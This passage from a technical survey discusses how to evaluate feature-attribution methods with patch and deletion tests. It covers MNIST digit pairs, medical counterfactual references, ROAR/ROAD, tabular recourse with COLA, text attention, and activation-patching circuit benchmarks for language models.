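Belahcen and Mussard use a threshold of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 13 of the 255 steps between black and white, so the list includes faint fringes that a person would hardly notice.

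The threshold affects weak rankings more than good ones. If blurry edges add 40 faint pixels that the classifier ignores in the misaligned example, the ideal ranking still needs six edits, but the random one needs 6 × 125 / 13, or about 58. A higher threshold would remove the faint pixels and bring the random figure back to 39. It would barely change the number of edits for the magnitude ranking, which already puts faint pixels last.

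If the threshold is too high, the test may never reach the endpoint. An optimiser might turn a 1 into a "7" by changing all 784 pixels by 0.03 each. The total distance would be only 0.84, far below the 7.17 of the generated images. With a threshold of 0.05, the list of changed pixels would be empty, so the tester would have nothing to copy even though the classifier classifies the endpoint as a 7. The same problem can occur to a lesser degree with any generated image, so it is worth comparing the classifier's probabilities for the true endpoint and the fully patched image. A large gap means that the threshold has excluded pixels that matter.

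Generated images also tend to differ slightly from the original across the whole image. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), Geiger, Wagner and colleagues warn that small artefacts can stand out in a plain difference map even when they barely affect the classifier. A tester can run the patch test at several thresholds, such as 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and check whether the attribution methods rank the same each time.

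### The endpoint also changes the ranking

So far the ideal ranking has been the same for every endpoint. But integrated gradients and similar methods use the second image to compute their scores, so changing that image also changes the order. Shih and colleagues measured this effect separately from the effect of the copied values. They ranked pixels using different reference images, then flipped each pixel from *x* to 1 − *x* regardless of the reference, so only the order of the flips could differ.

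The table shows their results for integrated gradients. The score is how much the gap between the original class's output and the target class's output falls, averaged over the first 100 flips. A higher score is better.

| Reference image | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.614 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Random images of the target class, averaged | 1.260 | 0.878 | 0.516 |
| Nearest training image of the target class | 1.249 | 0.861 | 0.485 |
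| Generated image of the target class | 1.421 | 0.921 | 0.494 |

Replacing the black image with any image of the target class made by far the largest difference, and roughly doubled the score on MNIST. The choice of target-class image mattered less, and closeness to the original doesn't explain the differences well. Random images were much further from the original than the nearest ones but did slightly better on all three collections, perhaps because averaging over many of them evens out their quirks. On MNIST, the generated and nearest images were equally close to the original, yet the generated ones scored clearly higher.

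These results apply partly to patching. They show that the endpoint can change a ranking enough to alter the curve. In a patch test, the endpoint also supplies the new values and determines which pixels are on the list, so its total effect is probably larger, but this experiment doesn't measure that. On SVHN, flipping every pixel produced a negative of the same house number, and the score went back to where it started. A patch test avoids this because it ends at an image of the target class.

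### Healthy versions of medical images

Geiger and colleagues argue for counterfactual reference images in medicine, where a black image can hide the disease. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, some disorders show up as missing pressure, recorded as low values. With a black reference, integrated gradients gives those areas scores near zero, just as it does the black pixels in an image of a 1. The researchers therefore want a reference that shows no sign of the disease, looks like a real scan and stays close to the patient's own scan.

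They also derive an error bound. Let *x* be the patient's image, *x*\* a perfect healthy version that differs only where the disease is, and *b* the reference actually used. If the gradient's rate of change is at most *L* and no pixel's gradient exceeds *G* in size, then

$$\big\|\text{IG}(x;b) - \text{IG}(x;x^*)\big\| \le \Big(\tfrac{L}{2}\,\|x-x^*\| + G\Big)\,\|b-x^*\| .$$

The error in the scores therefore can't exceed a multiple of the distance between the reference and the perfect reference. The same bound applies when the 1 is fixed and the 7 changes, because swapping the two images in integrated gradients only reverses the sign of every score.

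In a patch test, the order of the pixels matters more than their exact scores. If the total error is at most *E*, two pixels keep their order whenever their ideal scores differ by more than √2 · *E*. Pixels with closer scores may swap order.

The bound is a worst case, so a closer reference can still give worse scores than a more distant one. It also needs a finite *L*, which many common image networks don't have because their gradients jump from one value to another. Finally, it assumes a perfect counterfactual, which may exist for a patient with one healthy version but not for a handwritten 1, since there is no single correct way to turn it into a 7.

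The researchers tested the idea with a known answer by adding tumour-like shapes to healthy brain scans, which made the untouched scans the perfect counterfactuals. The heatmaps got gradually worse as the reference changed from the untouched scan to generated versions and then to a black image. On real scans, the researchers measured the share of attribution that fell outside the area marked as diseased (lower is better).

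| Map | Oesophagus pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, random healthy scan | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients, healthy version from a VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, healthy version from a diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Plain difference from the VAE's healthy version | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

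A VAE (variational autoencoder) is a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The researchers adjusted the compressed version until the classifier labeled the reconstructed scan healthy. The diffusion model didn't use the classifier, so its similar results are evidence that the gain didn't depend on exploiting the classifier's weaknesses.

A random healthy scan, the counterpart of a random real 7, did worse than a black image on both the X-rays and the brain scans. The plain difference, the counterpart of the magnitude ranking, did poorly throughout by this measure, which supports using the classifier when the endpoint has faint changes all over. But these figures measure agreement with medical annotations, and a classifier may rely on something outside the marked area, so they don't show which ranking would do best in a patch test.

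### Realistic at both ends, odd in between

Choosing the endpoint carefully doesn't make the half-patched images realistic. For example, Eckstein and colleagues discard counterfactuals that the classifier doesn't assign to the intended class, but this checks only the endpoint.

The closest evidence on such mixtures comes from Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They replaced parts of ImageNet photographs in random order and measured the classifier's remaining confidence in the original class. Confidence fell steeply when the new patches came from another training photograph, even though every pixel then came from a real image. It fell much more slowly when a diffusion model filled the gaps to match the surroundings. The researchers conclude that the contradictory content kept the classifier from using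 what was left of the original.

Combining two realistic images can produce a mixture that the classifier handles badly, and there is no obvious reason for this to happen only with photographs. The size of the effect on digits is uncertain because the donor photographs were random, while a patch test copies from one chosen class. A few white pixels on a black background may also be less confusing than a piece of a boat pasted into a photograph of a dog.

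Whether an image counts as odd also depends on the classifier. Blücher and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture. The one trained with a more elaborate procedure, which included many altered images, stayed confident even when flat patches of average colour covered much of the photograph. Human judgement is therefore a poor guide to which hybrids a network can handle.

A simple check is to record all ten class probabilities during a patch test. If probability shifts from 1 to 4 or 8 before it reaches 7, the classifier is classifying the hybrids as a digit that neither image contains.

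### Retraining and blurry maps

Hooker and colleagues retrained the classifier so that its accuracy would not fall just because the images were damaged. In their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), the tester deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image before retraining, so low accuracy should mean that those pixels carried information about the class.

A patch test has the same problem, because a change in the output can come from the information in the edit or from how unusual the edited image is. Retraining is hard to apply here because the tester would have to label the hybrids, and an image that is half 1 and half 7 has no correct label. It would also produce a different classifier from the one the attributions are meant to explain.

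Retraining has its own bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) traced it to the shape of the deleted area. On photographs of 200 bird species, they compared deleting random scattered pixels with deleting one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither method uses information about the classifier.

| Share of the image deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
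| Accuracy after retraining, scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy after retraining, one rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but it can't fill in a missing head. Since ROAR gives better scores for lower accuracy, it should favour maps whose high scores form compact areas. To test this, Song and colleagues blurred the heatmaps from several attribution methods and ran the benchmark again. Blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

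Blurring uses only the map itself, so by the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, it can't add information about the model. The improvement must come from how the new shapes interact with the images.

This argument holds for patch tests too. If blurring a heatmap before ranking the changed pixels makes the budget curve steeper, the gain doesn't come from extra information about the classifier. Blurring might help because neighbouring pixels would be copied together and form a stroke. It might also hurt, if the original ranking had found isolated pixels to which the classifier is unusually sensitive. Either result would be informative, and the comparison takes only one more run through the edits.

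### When the shape gives the answer away

The network that Rong and colleagues trained on masks alone points to a related flaw in ROAR. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good attribution method marks the object. Deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole on that side, and a retrained classifier can learn the answer from the hole's position. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives a good method a bad score.

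A patch test doesn't retrain the classifier, so the classifier can't learn a new code of this kind. The shape of the selected set still matters because the classifier already responds to strokes. When the copied pixels change from black to white, they draw that shape in the hybrid. If they form a bar, the classifier responds to a bar, which is what the test is supposed to detect.

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the edits harder to notice. It fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (one sixth for each direct neighbour and one twelfth for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves for all of them together.

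The researchers then compared how different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Versions compared | Flat colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the most or the least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Deleting the most or the least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
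| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With less conspicuous edits, the versions agreed much better and retraining hardly mattered. It is reasonable to expect something similar from a patch test whose endpoint closely fits the start image, but none of these studies has tested that. ROAD still favored compact areas. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

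### Rankings that reverse

Blücher and colleagues show that the test's result can depend a lot on what replaces the removed patches. They built 40 versions of the deletion test from five ways of filling the gaps, four patch sizes and two networks. These produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when they removed the most important patches first, and 23 when they removed the least important first.

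One example compares integrated gradients with plain gradients and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. The table lists the methods from best to worst.

| Replacement | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from another training photograph | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradients | LRP, gradients, integrated gradients |
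| Patches from a diffusion model | LRP, gradients, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradients |

Integrated gradients ranks first or last depending on the combination, so anyone who wanted to promote it could choose one in which it ranks first. The effect was milder in Kakati and Puhan's comparison, where blurred replacements removed one method's lead on the larger network.

In a patch test, the endpoint supplies every replacement value, so the tester chooses an endpoint instead of a way to fill gaps. A tester who tries ten different 7s and reports one has as much freedom as one who tries ten ways of filling gaps. It is safer to fix the rule for choosing endpoints in advance, use several 7s for each 1, and report how often the ranking of the methods changes.

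Hama and colleagues subtract the curve for one direction from the curve for the other. In the deletion tests, this cut the number of different rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements were mostly between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Subtraction may also help patch tests, if the order at the bottom of each ranking is more than noise.

Blücher and colleagues also checked whether Shapley values do best only because they use the same replacements as the test. Their combined score was 0.47 with matching replacements and 0.40 with the worst mismatch, still above LRP's 0.35. A patch test could include a similar check by aligning two 7s, computing the ranking with one, and patching from the other. If the ranking still does well, it reflects something that the two 7s share.

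### Are four pixels a stroke?

The best ranking on Belahcen and Mussard's pair reached one half after four edits. Strokes in MNIST are usually two or three pixels thick, so four pixels make a dot or a short dash. The classifier may be detecting the beginning of a bar in the right place, or it may be sensitive to a few bright pixels that would mean nothing to a person.

Research on adversarial attacks makes the less flattering explanation plausible, because some attacks change a classifier's answer to a photograph by altering only a few pixels, or even one. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure that resembles a greedy search for the best patching order. It goes through the pixels one at a time, starting with those that are most sensitive according to a substitute network's gradients. For each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering the red,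 green and blue values, and keeps a change if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake.

A patch tester has less freedom than an attacker, because the tester can copy only the endpoint's values and only at the changed pixels. An attribution method also doesn't search directly for the fewest edits that change the classifier's answer. But there are about 5.6 million ways to choose four of the 109 changed pixels, and some of those sets might fool the classifier without resembling part of a 7. The high scores on the bar and hook in Belahcen and Mussard's heatmap are some evidence that the classifier responds to strokes, but they come mostly from hybrids with dozens of copied pixels.

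Several checks could separate the two explanations:

- **A second classifier.** The tester keeps the order of edits and scores the hybrids with a network trained separately, preferably of another type. If only the original network changes its answer, the edits probably exploit a quirk. Agreement is weaker evidence, because adversarial images sometimes fool other networks too.
- **Patching by region.** The tester copies blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, or whole strokes, in order of their total scores. Blücher and colleagues found that when they pasted in patches from other photographs, classifiers coped better with a few large patches than with many small ones covering the same area. If a ranking does well with single pixels and badly with regions, isolated specks probably explain its success.
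- **Other 1s.** The tester makes the same four edits to a few hundred other 1s, after lining up the stems. The beginning of a bar should push most of them towards 7. A quirk of one image shouldn't.
- **Two 1s.** The tester searches for a few pixels from a second 1 that make the classifier call the first one a 7. If the search succeeds, the classifier can change its answer without receiving any part of a 7.

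Redrawing the edited area with an image generator, as Cohen and colleagues' inpainting test does, would also make the half-patched images more realistic. But the generator would then determine part of the edit, and the budget would no longer be a count of copied pixels.

### The case for keeping odd images

The test is defensible as it stands if the aim is to describe this particular classifier, because the classifier's response to odd images is part of its behaviour. If four stray pixels make it answer 7, anyone who relies on it to read forms or postcodes would want to know. Smoothing the half-patched images until they look natural could hide that weakness.

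Geiger and colleagues ran into the same distinction when they tried deletion tests on their medical images. They took the map made with a black reference and set every score outside the diseased area to zero. If the test measured medical relevance, this corrected map should have ranked among the best, but it didn't do so consistently on any of the three collections. The classifier might have been using information elsewhere in the scan, or the replaced pixels might have pushed the images too far from normal ones. The researchers couldn't tell which, and they stopped treating the test as a measure of medically meaningful attribution. They accept that it may still show which pixels matter to the classifier.

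The defence works for a claim such as "these four edits make this network answer 7", which the test establishes directly. It doesn't support the claim that the network recognises ordinary 7s by those four pixels, because an ordinary 7 has a whole bar, and the network may respond quite differently to that than to a few specks beside a 1.

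## Does the test work on tables, text and the inside of a network?

The test works on tables, text and the inside of a network, with some changes. It needs only a pair of inputs that get different answers, parts that the tester can copy from one to the other, and a ranking of those parts.

| Setting | Start | Endpoint | One unit of budget | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of a table | A refused loan applicant | A similar applicant whom the model accepts | One changed feature | A set share of the full change in output |
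| Text, by deletion | The full text | An empty text | One word or sentence removed | Any other answer |
| Text, by swapping | One sentence | A paired sentence with another label | One swapped word | A set probability for the new label |
| Inside a network | The network's activity on one prompt | Its activity on a paired prompt | One component or connection | Usually none, because the score covers the whole curve |

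### Choosing which changes to keep

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and a program generates a similar applicant whom the model would accept. The two applicants differ in seven features, but the real applicant can change only three. Choosing which three to change is a patch test with the number of edits fixed at *K* = 3.

*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) presents COLA (counterfactuals with limited actions) for this problem. COLA takes a set of rows with the unwanted answer and a set of counterfactual rows from any generator, then follows four steps.

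1. Pair each start row with a counterfactual row so that the total squared distance is as small as possible, which is a problem known as optimal transport.
2. Compute a Shapley value for each feature of each row, with the paired row as the reference.
3. Drop the signs and rescale the scores so that they add up to 1 over the whole table.
4. Draw the allowed number of cells at random, using the scores as probabilities, and copy the counterfactual values into them.

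The last two steps differ from a patch test, which keeps the attributions' signs and copies pixels in a fixed order. COLA draws its changes at random, so a plan with three changes may not include both changes from the plan with two.

You and colleagues tested COLA on four datasets, with five generators and twelve types of classifier. They measured how much of the original counterfactual's effect remained:

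$$\text{effect} = 1 - \frac{D\big(f(z),\, y^*\big)}{D\big(f(x),\, y^*\big)},$$

where *x* is the original rows, *z* the partly changed rows, *y*\* the model's outputs for the full counterfactuals, and *D* a distance between two sets of outputs. The table gives the average number of changed features at which the effect reached 80% or 100%. The third column is an estimate from the shares that they published.

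| Dataset | Features | Changed in the full counterfactual | Ordinary Shapley, 80% | COLA, 80% | COLA, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 9 | about 7 | 5.29 | 1.70 | 3.13 |
| Hotel Bookings | 29 | about 17 | 8.55 | 2.50 | 4.44 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 15 | about 8 | – | 1.25 | 2.45 |
| HELOC (home credit) | 23 | about 17 | – | 2.35 | 7.75 |

COLA kept the full effect with 26% to 45% of the original changes. The number of changes needed depends heavily on the target, as it does for K@τ. On HELOC, the last fifth of the effect took more than twice as many changes as the first four fifths.

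The ordinary Shapley ranking uses the model's training data as its reference instead of the paired row. Both methods copy the same values, so this comparison isolates the ranking, as a patch test does. In image experiments by Eckstein and colleagues and by Shih and colleagues, attribution methods also did better with a counterfactual as the reference. The dashes mean that the ranking missed the target, probably because the number of changes was limited.

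The choice of endpoint also matters for tables. When You et al. paired rows at random, reaching 80% took 10.63 changes instead of 2.50 on Hotel Bookings, and 2.58 instead of 1.25 on COMPAS. Random pairing changes both the ranking and the copied values, so these figures combine the two effects.

All six methods in the experiment use Shapley values. None orders the changes at random or by size, so the results don't show how well such simple rules would have done. Random order is a much stronger baseline on tables than on images. For example, if there are seven features to change and changing any one of three of them is enough to change the answer, a random order reaches one of those three after two edits on average.

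A short list of changes also avoids two problems of the pixel test. A tester can compute exact Shapley values for a row and find the best set of changes at every budget, because seven changes give only 128 hybrids and seventeen give 131,072. When many rows share one budget, You et al. prove that finding the best set is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general), even for a linear model with a single feature. They could still compute the best possible result for German Credit in a version of the problem where the pairing was already known. COLA came close to that result with one generator but fell short with another.

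Zhu and You (2026), in *xai-cola*, released the method as a software library. On German Credit and COMPAS, the library removed between 8% and 45% of the changes, compared with 55% and 70% in the earlier paper. The figures aren't directly comparable because the classifiers and some of the generators were different. The share removed by the library depended heavily on the generator. With a neural network on COMPAS, it removed 45.3% of one generator's changes and 8.2% of another's. A high percentage may therefore show mainly that the generator made many unnecessary changes.

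### When an edit is an action

Every pixel takes the same effort to copy, but some changes to a person's circumstances are harder than others. Suppose an applicant's probability of approval is 0.40. Earning 10,000 more a year would add 0.15, while closing an unused credit card and paying off a small overdraft would add 0.06 each. The raise takes the probability past 0.5 in one edit and the smaller changes take two, so K@0.5 ranks the raise higher, although most people would find the smaller changes easier. Plotting the probability against total effort instead of the number of edits would fix this, but the tester would have to know how much effort each change takes, which differs from person to person.

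Some edits are not feasible. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) gives examples from lending in which the counterfactual requires a million-dollar salary or a different gender. You et al. say that their method does not authorise changes to features such as sex, race or age, and they recommend that domain experts decide which changes are feasible. A tester can exclude the forbidden features before ranking. If the remaining changes can't bring the model to the target, the endpoint is no use to that applicant.

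Hybrids can also be impossible. Many models store a category as several columns of zeros and ones. If the columns for housing are "owns", "rents" and "lives rent-free", turning an owner into a renter changes (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Copying only the second column gives (1, 1, 0), someone who both owns and rents the same home. Zhu and You avoid this by scoring and copying each original feature as a whole. That doesn't help with separate features that depend on each other. For example, copying 15 years of employment from the counterfactual to a 24-year-old still produces an impossible person, and no applicant can follow that advice.

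*Generating Counterfactual Explanations Using Cardinality Constraints* (2024) restricts the search to counterfactuals that change at most *k* features. The search can then choose values that work well with only *k* changes, whereas COLA has to take its values from a counterfactual designed to work as a whole. The limit is useful only if people find short lists of changes easier to use. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* pointed out in 2020 that this was a psychological claim that explainable AI researchers had not specifically tested.

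### How confident should the target be?

An applicant who reaches a probability of 0.52 has technically changed the model's answer. But a slightly wrong income figure or a retrained model could change it back. Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, therefore let the user choose the confidence before the search begins. If *M* is the model's probability, *d* the cost of a change and ε a small tolerance, their method looks for

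$$\min_{x'}\, d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad |M(x') - \tau| \le \varepsilon .$$

On a dataset about survival after breast cancer surgery, with features scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.10 in Euclidean distance was enough to reach a confidence of 0.92. Abeyrathna and colleagues report perfect robustness on several of their benchmarks.

In a patch test, changing τ only moves the target along the same curve. Their method searches for a new endpoint at each τ, so it may find a way to reach 0.9 with a smaller overall change than adding to the changes that reached 0.5 would require.

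High confidence doesn't guarantee a wide margin, though. On Belahcen and Mussard's pair of digits, three edits chosen by the best ranking raised the confidence from below one half to above 0.9, so undoing those three would reverse the change. A more direct check is to undo each edit in turn, or alter its value slightly, and see whether the answer changes back.

### Counting deletions in text

Early tests of this kind for text removed parts of the input until the answer changed. Many examined attention weights, the numbers that set how much a network draws on each word or sentence. These weights add up to 1 and can look like importance scores.

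Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested that reading on classifiers of reviews and of questions posted online. They set attention weights to zero in ranked order and counted how many they had to remove to change the answer. After each removal they rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, because otherwise the network's summary of the document would have shrunk towards zero, which never happens in training.

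Serrano and Smith compared four removal orders: by attention weight, by gradient, by the product of the two, and at random. Attention order often changed the answer sooner than random order, but it did much worse than the two orders that used gradients. For ten of the 16 models that processed words in context, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the texts. Beating random order was therefore weak evidence that attention weights were a good guide to importance. Serrano and Smith cite a 2018 paper by Nguyen as an earlier, similar comparison of importance orders.

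Redundancy makes deletion counts hard to interpret. For one type of model, Serrano and Smith removed either the sentence with the highest weight or a random one from each text. On all four datasets, neither removal changed the answer for 84% to 90% of the texts. If five sentences each show that a question is about sport, a deletion test has to remove all five, however good the ranking is.

The count also depends on the model. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) measured the share of a network's internal word representations that had to be erased before its answer changed. When representations were erased in order of attention, a standard network often had to lose a large share of them. In two networks trained to keep their representations different from each other, the answer changed after a much smaller share was erased. This may mean that attention is a better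 guide in these networks, or that their answers are easier to change. The paper also includes results for erasing representations in random order on the same networks, which helps to separate the two explanations.

Deletion has no target class. Serrano and Smith left out texts whose answer stayed the same even after they had removed everything. This treats all four removal orders equally, but it excludes texts already assigned to the classifier's default class, the one it gives when nothing is left.

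### Rewriting and swapping words

More recent work usually has a language model rewrite the text. In *FITCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) used an attribution method to find the most important words for a BERT model trained to classify news articles or film reviews. They then gave those words to a larger model and asked it for a version of the text with a different label.

With Llama3-8B as the larger model, rewriting news articles based on important words identified by SHAP changed the label 98.0% of the time, with an edit distance of 0.27 (edits as a share of the article's length). When Llama chose the important words itself, the figures were 93.5% and 0.61. So the attributions seemed to help the model make smaller, more effective edits. The result was less clear with Qwen2.5-72B. Using SHAP's words raised its success rate from 21.5% to 25.0% but also raised the edit distance from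 0.22 to 0.74.

The full method also gives the larger model examples of successful rewrites. With Qwen2.5-72B on news articles, leaving out the important words lowered the success rate by only 2 to 5 percentage points for three of the four attribution methods. For the fourth, plain gradients, the rate fell from 77.0% to 41.5%. Halving the number of examples lowered the rate by 22 to 64 points, so the examples mattered more than the ranking.

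These results are also indirect evidence about the attributions, because the important words came from BERT, but the model that wrote the new text also judged whether the label had changed. Wang and colleagues report that more faithful attributions correlated strongly with better rewritten texts, and that the two rankings matched perfectly on the news articles. But they ranked only four attribution methods, and two random orders of four items match one time in 24.

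Swapping words between paired sentences is closer to the patch test than either deletion or free rewriting. Suppose we want to change "The plot is clever and the acting superb" into "The plot is stale and the acting wooden". Deleting "clever" leaves a broken sentence, but replacing it with "stale" gives "The plot is stale and the acting superb", which a reviewer could have written. The swap also pushes the classifier towards a known class, and each edit comes from a fixed list, so it is clear what the number of edits measures.

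Good pairs reduce the problem of unnatural hybrids, but alignment can be harder for text than for digits. "I would not recommend it" has one more word than "I would recommend it", so every word after "not" moves one place. Copying by position would treat the moved words as changes, just as it does when the stem of a 7 sits further left than the stem of a 1. Grammar also links words, so going from "The dog barks" to "The dogs bark" one word at a time passes through "The dogs barks" or "The dog bark". The tester can align the words first and copy linked words together. A rewriting method could supply the endpoints, and the patch test could then show which of its edits were needed to change the classifier's answer.

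### Patching the inside of a network

Researchers use a similar procedure, called activation patching, inside language models. A model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should predict "Mary". The tester runs the model on a paired prompt that calls for a different name and records each component's output. The tester then reruns the first prompt, replacing one component's output with the recorded one. If the prediction moves towards the other name, that component matters for the task. Replacing more components in ranked order produces a budget curve.

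In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look for the parts of a language model responsible for a task, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note one argument for using paired prompts, which is that each component then takes only values it would have on a real input. The same is true of each pixel in a patch test, but that doesn't make the hybrid images realistic.

Pairs are much easier to control here. The benchmark has 40,000 prompts for the naming task, and every name is a single token, so the two prompts line up. It also fixes each example's paired prompt in advance, so researchers can't try several and report the best one. The choice of pair still determines what is being tested. If the paired prompt contains a random new name, the test examines how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

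Interactions are harder to deal with inside a network. Changing one pixel leaves the other pixels as they were, but later components of a network take their inputs from earlier ones, so overwriting one early component can change many others that the tester hasn't counted.

### Curves for circuits

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. It consists of components and the connections between them. To test a ranking of the connections, Mueller and colleagues begin with all of them carrying activity from the paired prompt, then restore the normal activity in the top-ranked fraction *k*. They call the restored share of the model's behaviour its faithfulness:

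$$f(k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where *m* is the difference between the logits of the two answers, *C*ₖ the model with the fraction *k* restored, ∅ the model with nothing restored, and 𝒩 the normal model. This gives two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk .$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the counterpart of the patch test's AUC, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, and lower is better. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can push *f* above 1. If *f* were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD 0.2, while if *f* were 0.8 at every size, CPR would be 0.8 and CMD would still be 0.2. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests CPR for finding what makes a model do well,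 and CMD for explaining everything it does, including unwanted behaviour.

The table shows some of the CMD scores on three tasks: the naming task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and a set of difficult school science questions.

| Ranking of connections | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, colours | Llama-3.1, names | Llama-3.1, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
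| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP with average activity | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Exact patching measures the effect of changing each connection alone, so it corresponds to Equal Surplus in the MNIST experiment. It needs a separate run for each connection. EAP (edge attribution patching) estimates those effects from gradients in a few runs, and EAP-IG averages the gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does. Information flow routes identifies components whose outputs closely resemble the inputs of later ones, without any patching.

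Exact patching, which EAP only approximates, did very well on GPT-2 Small but poorly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that the effects of single changes may not predict the combined effect of many, a weakness Equal Surplus shares.

EAP usually did worse when it used average activity instead of activity from the paired prompt. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the test also uses the paired prompts. The Shapley rankings have the same advantage in a patch test.

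The random scores suggest that connections depend strongly on each other. If the behaviour returned linearly as random connections were restored, CMD would be about 0.5. The observed scores are near 0.75, the value for a curve that stays at zero until half of the connections are in place and reaches 1 only at the end. A random half of the connections therefore seems to restore almost none of the behaviour, which makes random order a weak baseline. This low recovery makes sense if information has to travel along whole paths, because one missing link breaks a path.

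CMD scores differ little between very small circuits. The benchmark measures ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and computes the area on a linear scale. A ranking that restores everything with 0.1% of the connections scores 0. One that restores nothing below 1% and everything from there scores about 0.007, even though it needs ten times as many connections. A logarithmic scale would show that difference.

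Signs also cause problems here, because a method may correctly give a component a large negative attribution. If the tester then ranks components by absolute value, that component enters the circuit early, lowers *f* and makes CMD worse, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out. Researchers still use the score to compare new methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, uses it to test a replacement for integrated gradients on Llama 3.1.

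### A ranking made without paired prompts

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Their method, spectral circuit analysis (SCA), uses 100 prompts per task and five paraphrases of each. It averages the gradients over the paraphrases, finds the main directions that the averaged gradients share within each layer, and gives high scores to heads that account for much of those directions. SCA needs no paired prompts, so it lacks the advantage EAP gets from using the same pairs as the test.

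The test patches the *K* highest-ranked heads and measures how much of the gap between the two runs is left. The score is 1 at *K* = 0 and 0 when all 144 heads are patched, and a better ranking makes it fall faster. Zhang and colleagues compared SCA with six other rankings on six tasks.

| Ranking | How it scores a head | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Five shuffles | Falls roughly in a straight line |
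| Magnitude | Size of the gradient | Close to random |
| Direction | How consistently the gradients point the same way | No better than random at most budgets on four tasks |
| EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL | Estimated effect of patching with a paired prompt | Close to SCA overall, but behind it within the first ten heads on four tasks |

The Direction result shows why the random ranking is worth including, since a plausible score turned out to carry little useful information. With only five shuffles, however, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/6, even if a ranking beats all five. Both models are also small, with 124 million parameters in GPT-2 Small and 162 million in the other, and the curves cover only attention heads.

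Zhang and colleagues describe the direction of patching in two opposite ways. Their formula restores normal activity during a run on the altered prompt, but the caption of their main plot describes putting altered activity into a normal run. The direction can change the curve, as it can with pixels.

Earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 heads for the naming task. The top ten heads in both the SCA and EAP-IG rankings all belong to it, whereas only about two of ten randomly chosen heads would. The earlier researchers also used patching, so the agreement is partly due to the similarity of the methods.

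Mueller and colleagues used a stricter check that pixel tests usually lack. They trained a small model to use a circuit they had chosen, then measured how often each method ranked a connection in that circuit above one outside it. The best version of EAP-IG scored 81% and exact patching of one connection at a time scored 28%, where guessing would score 50%.
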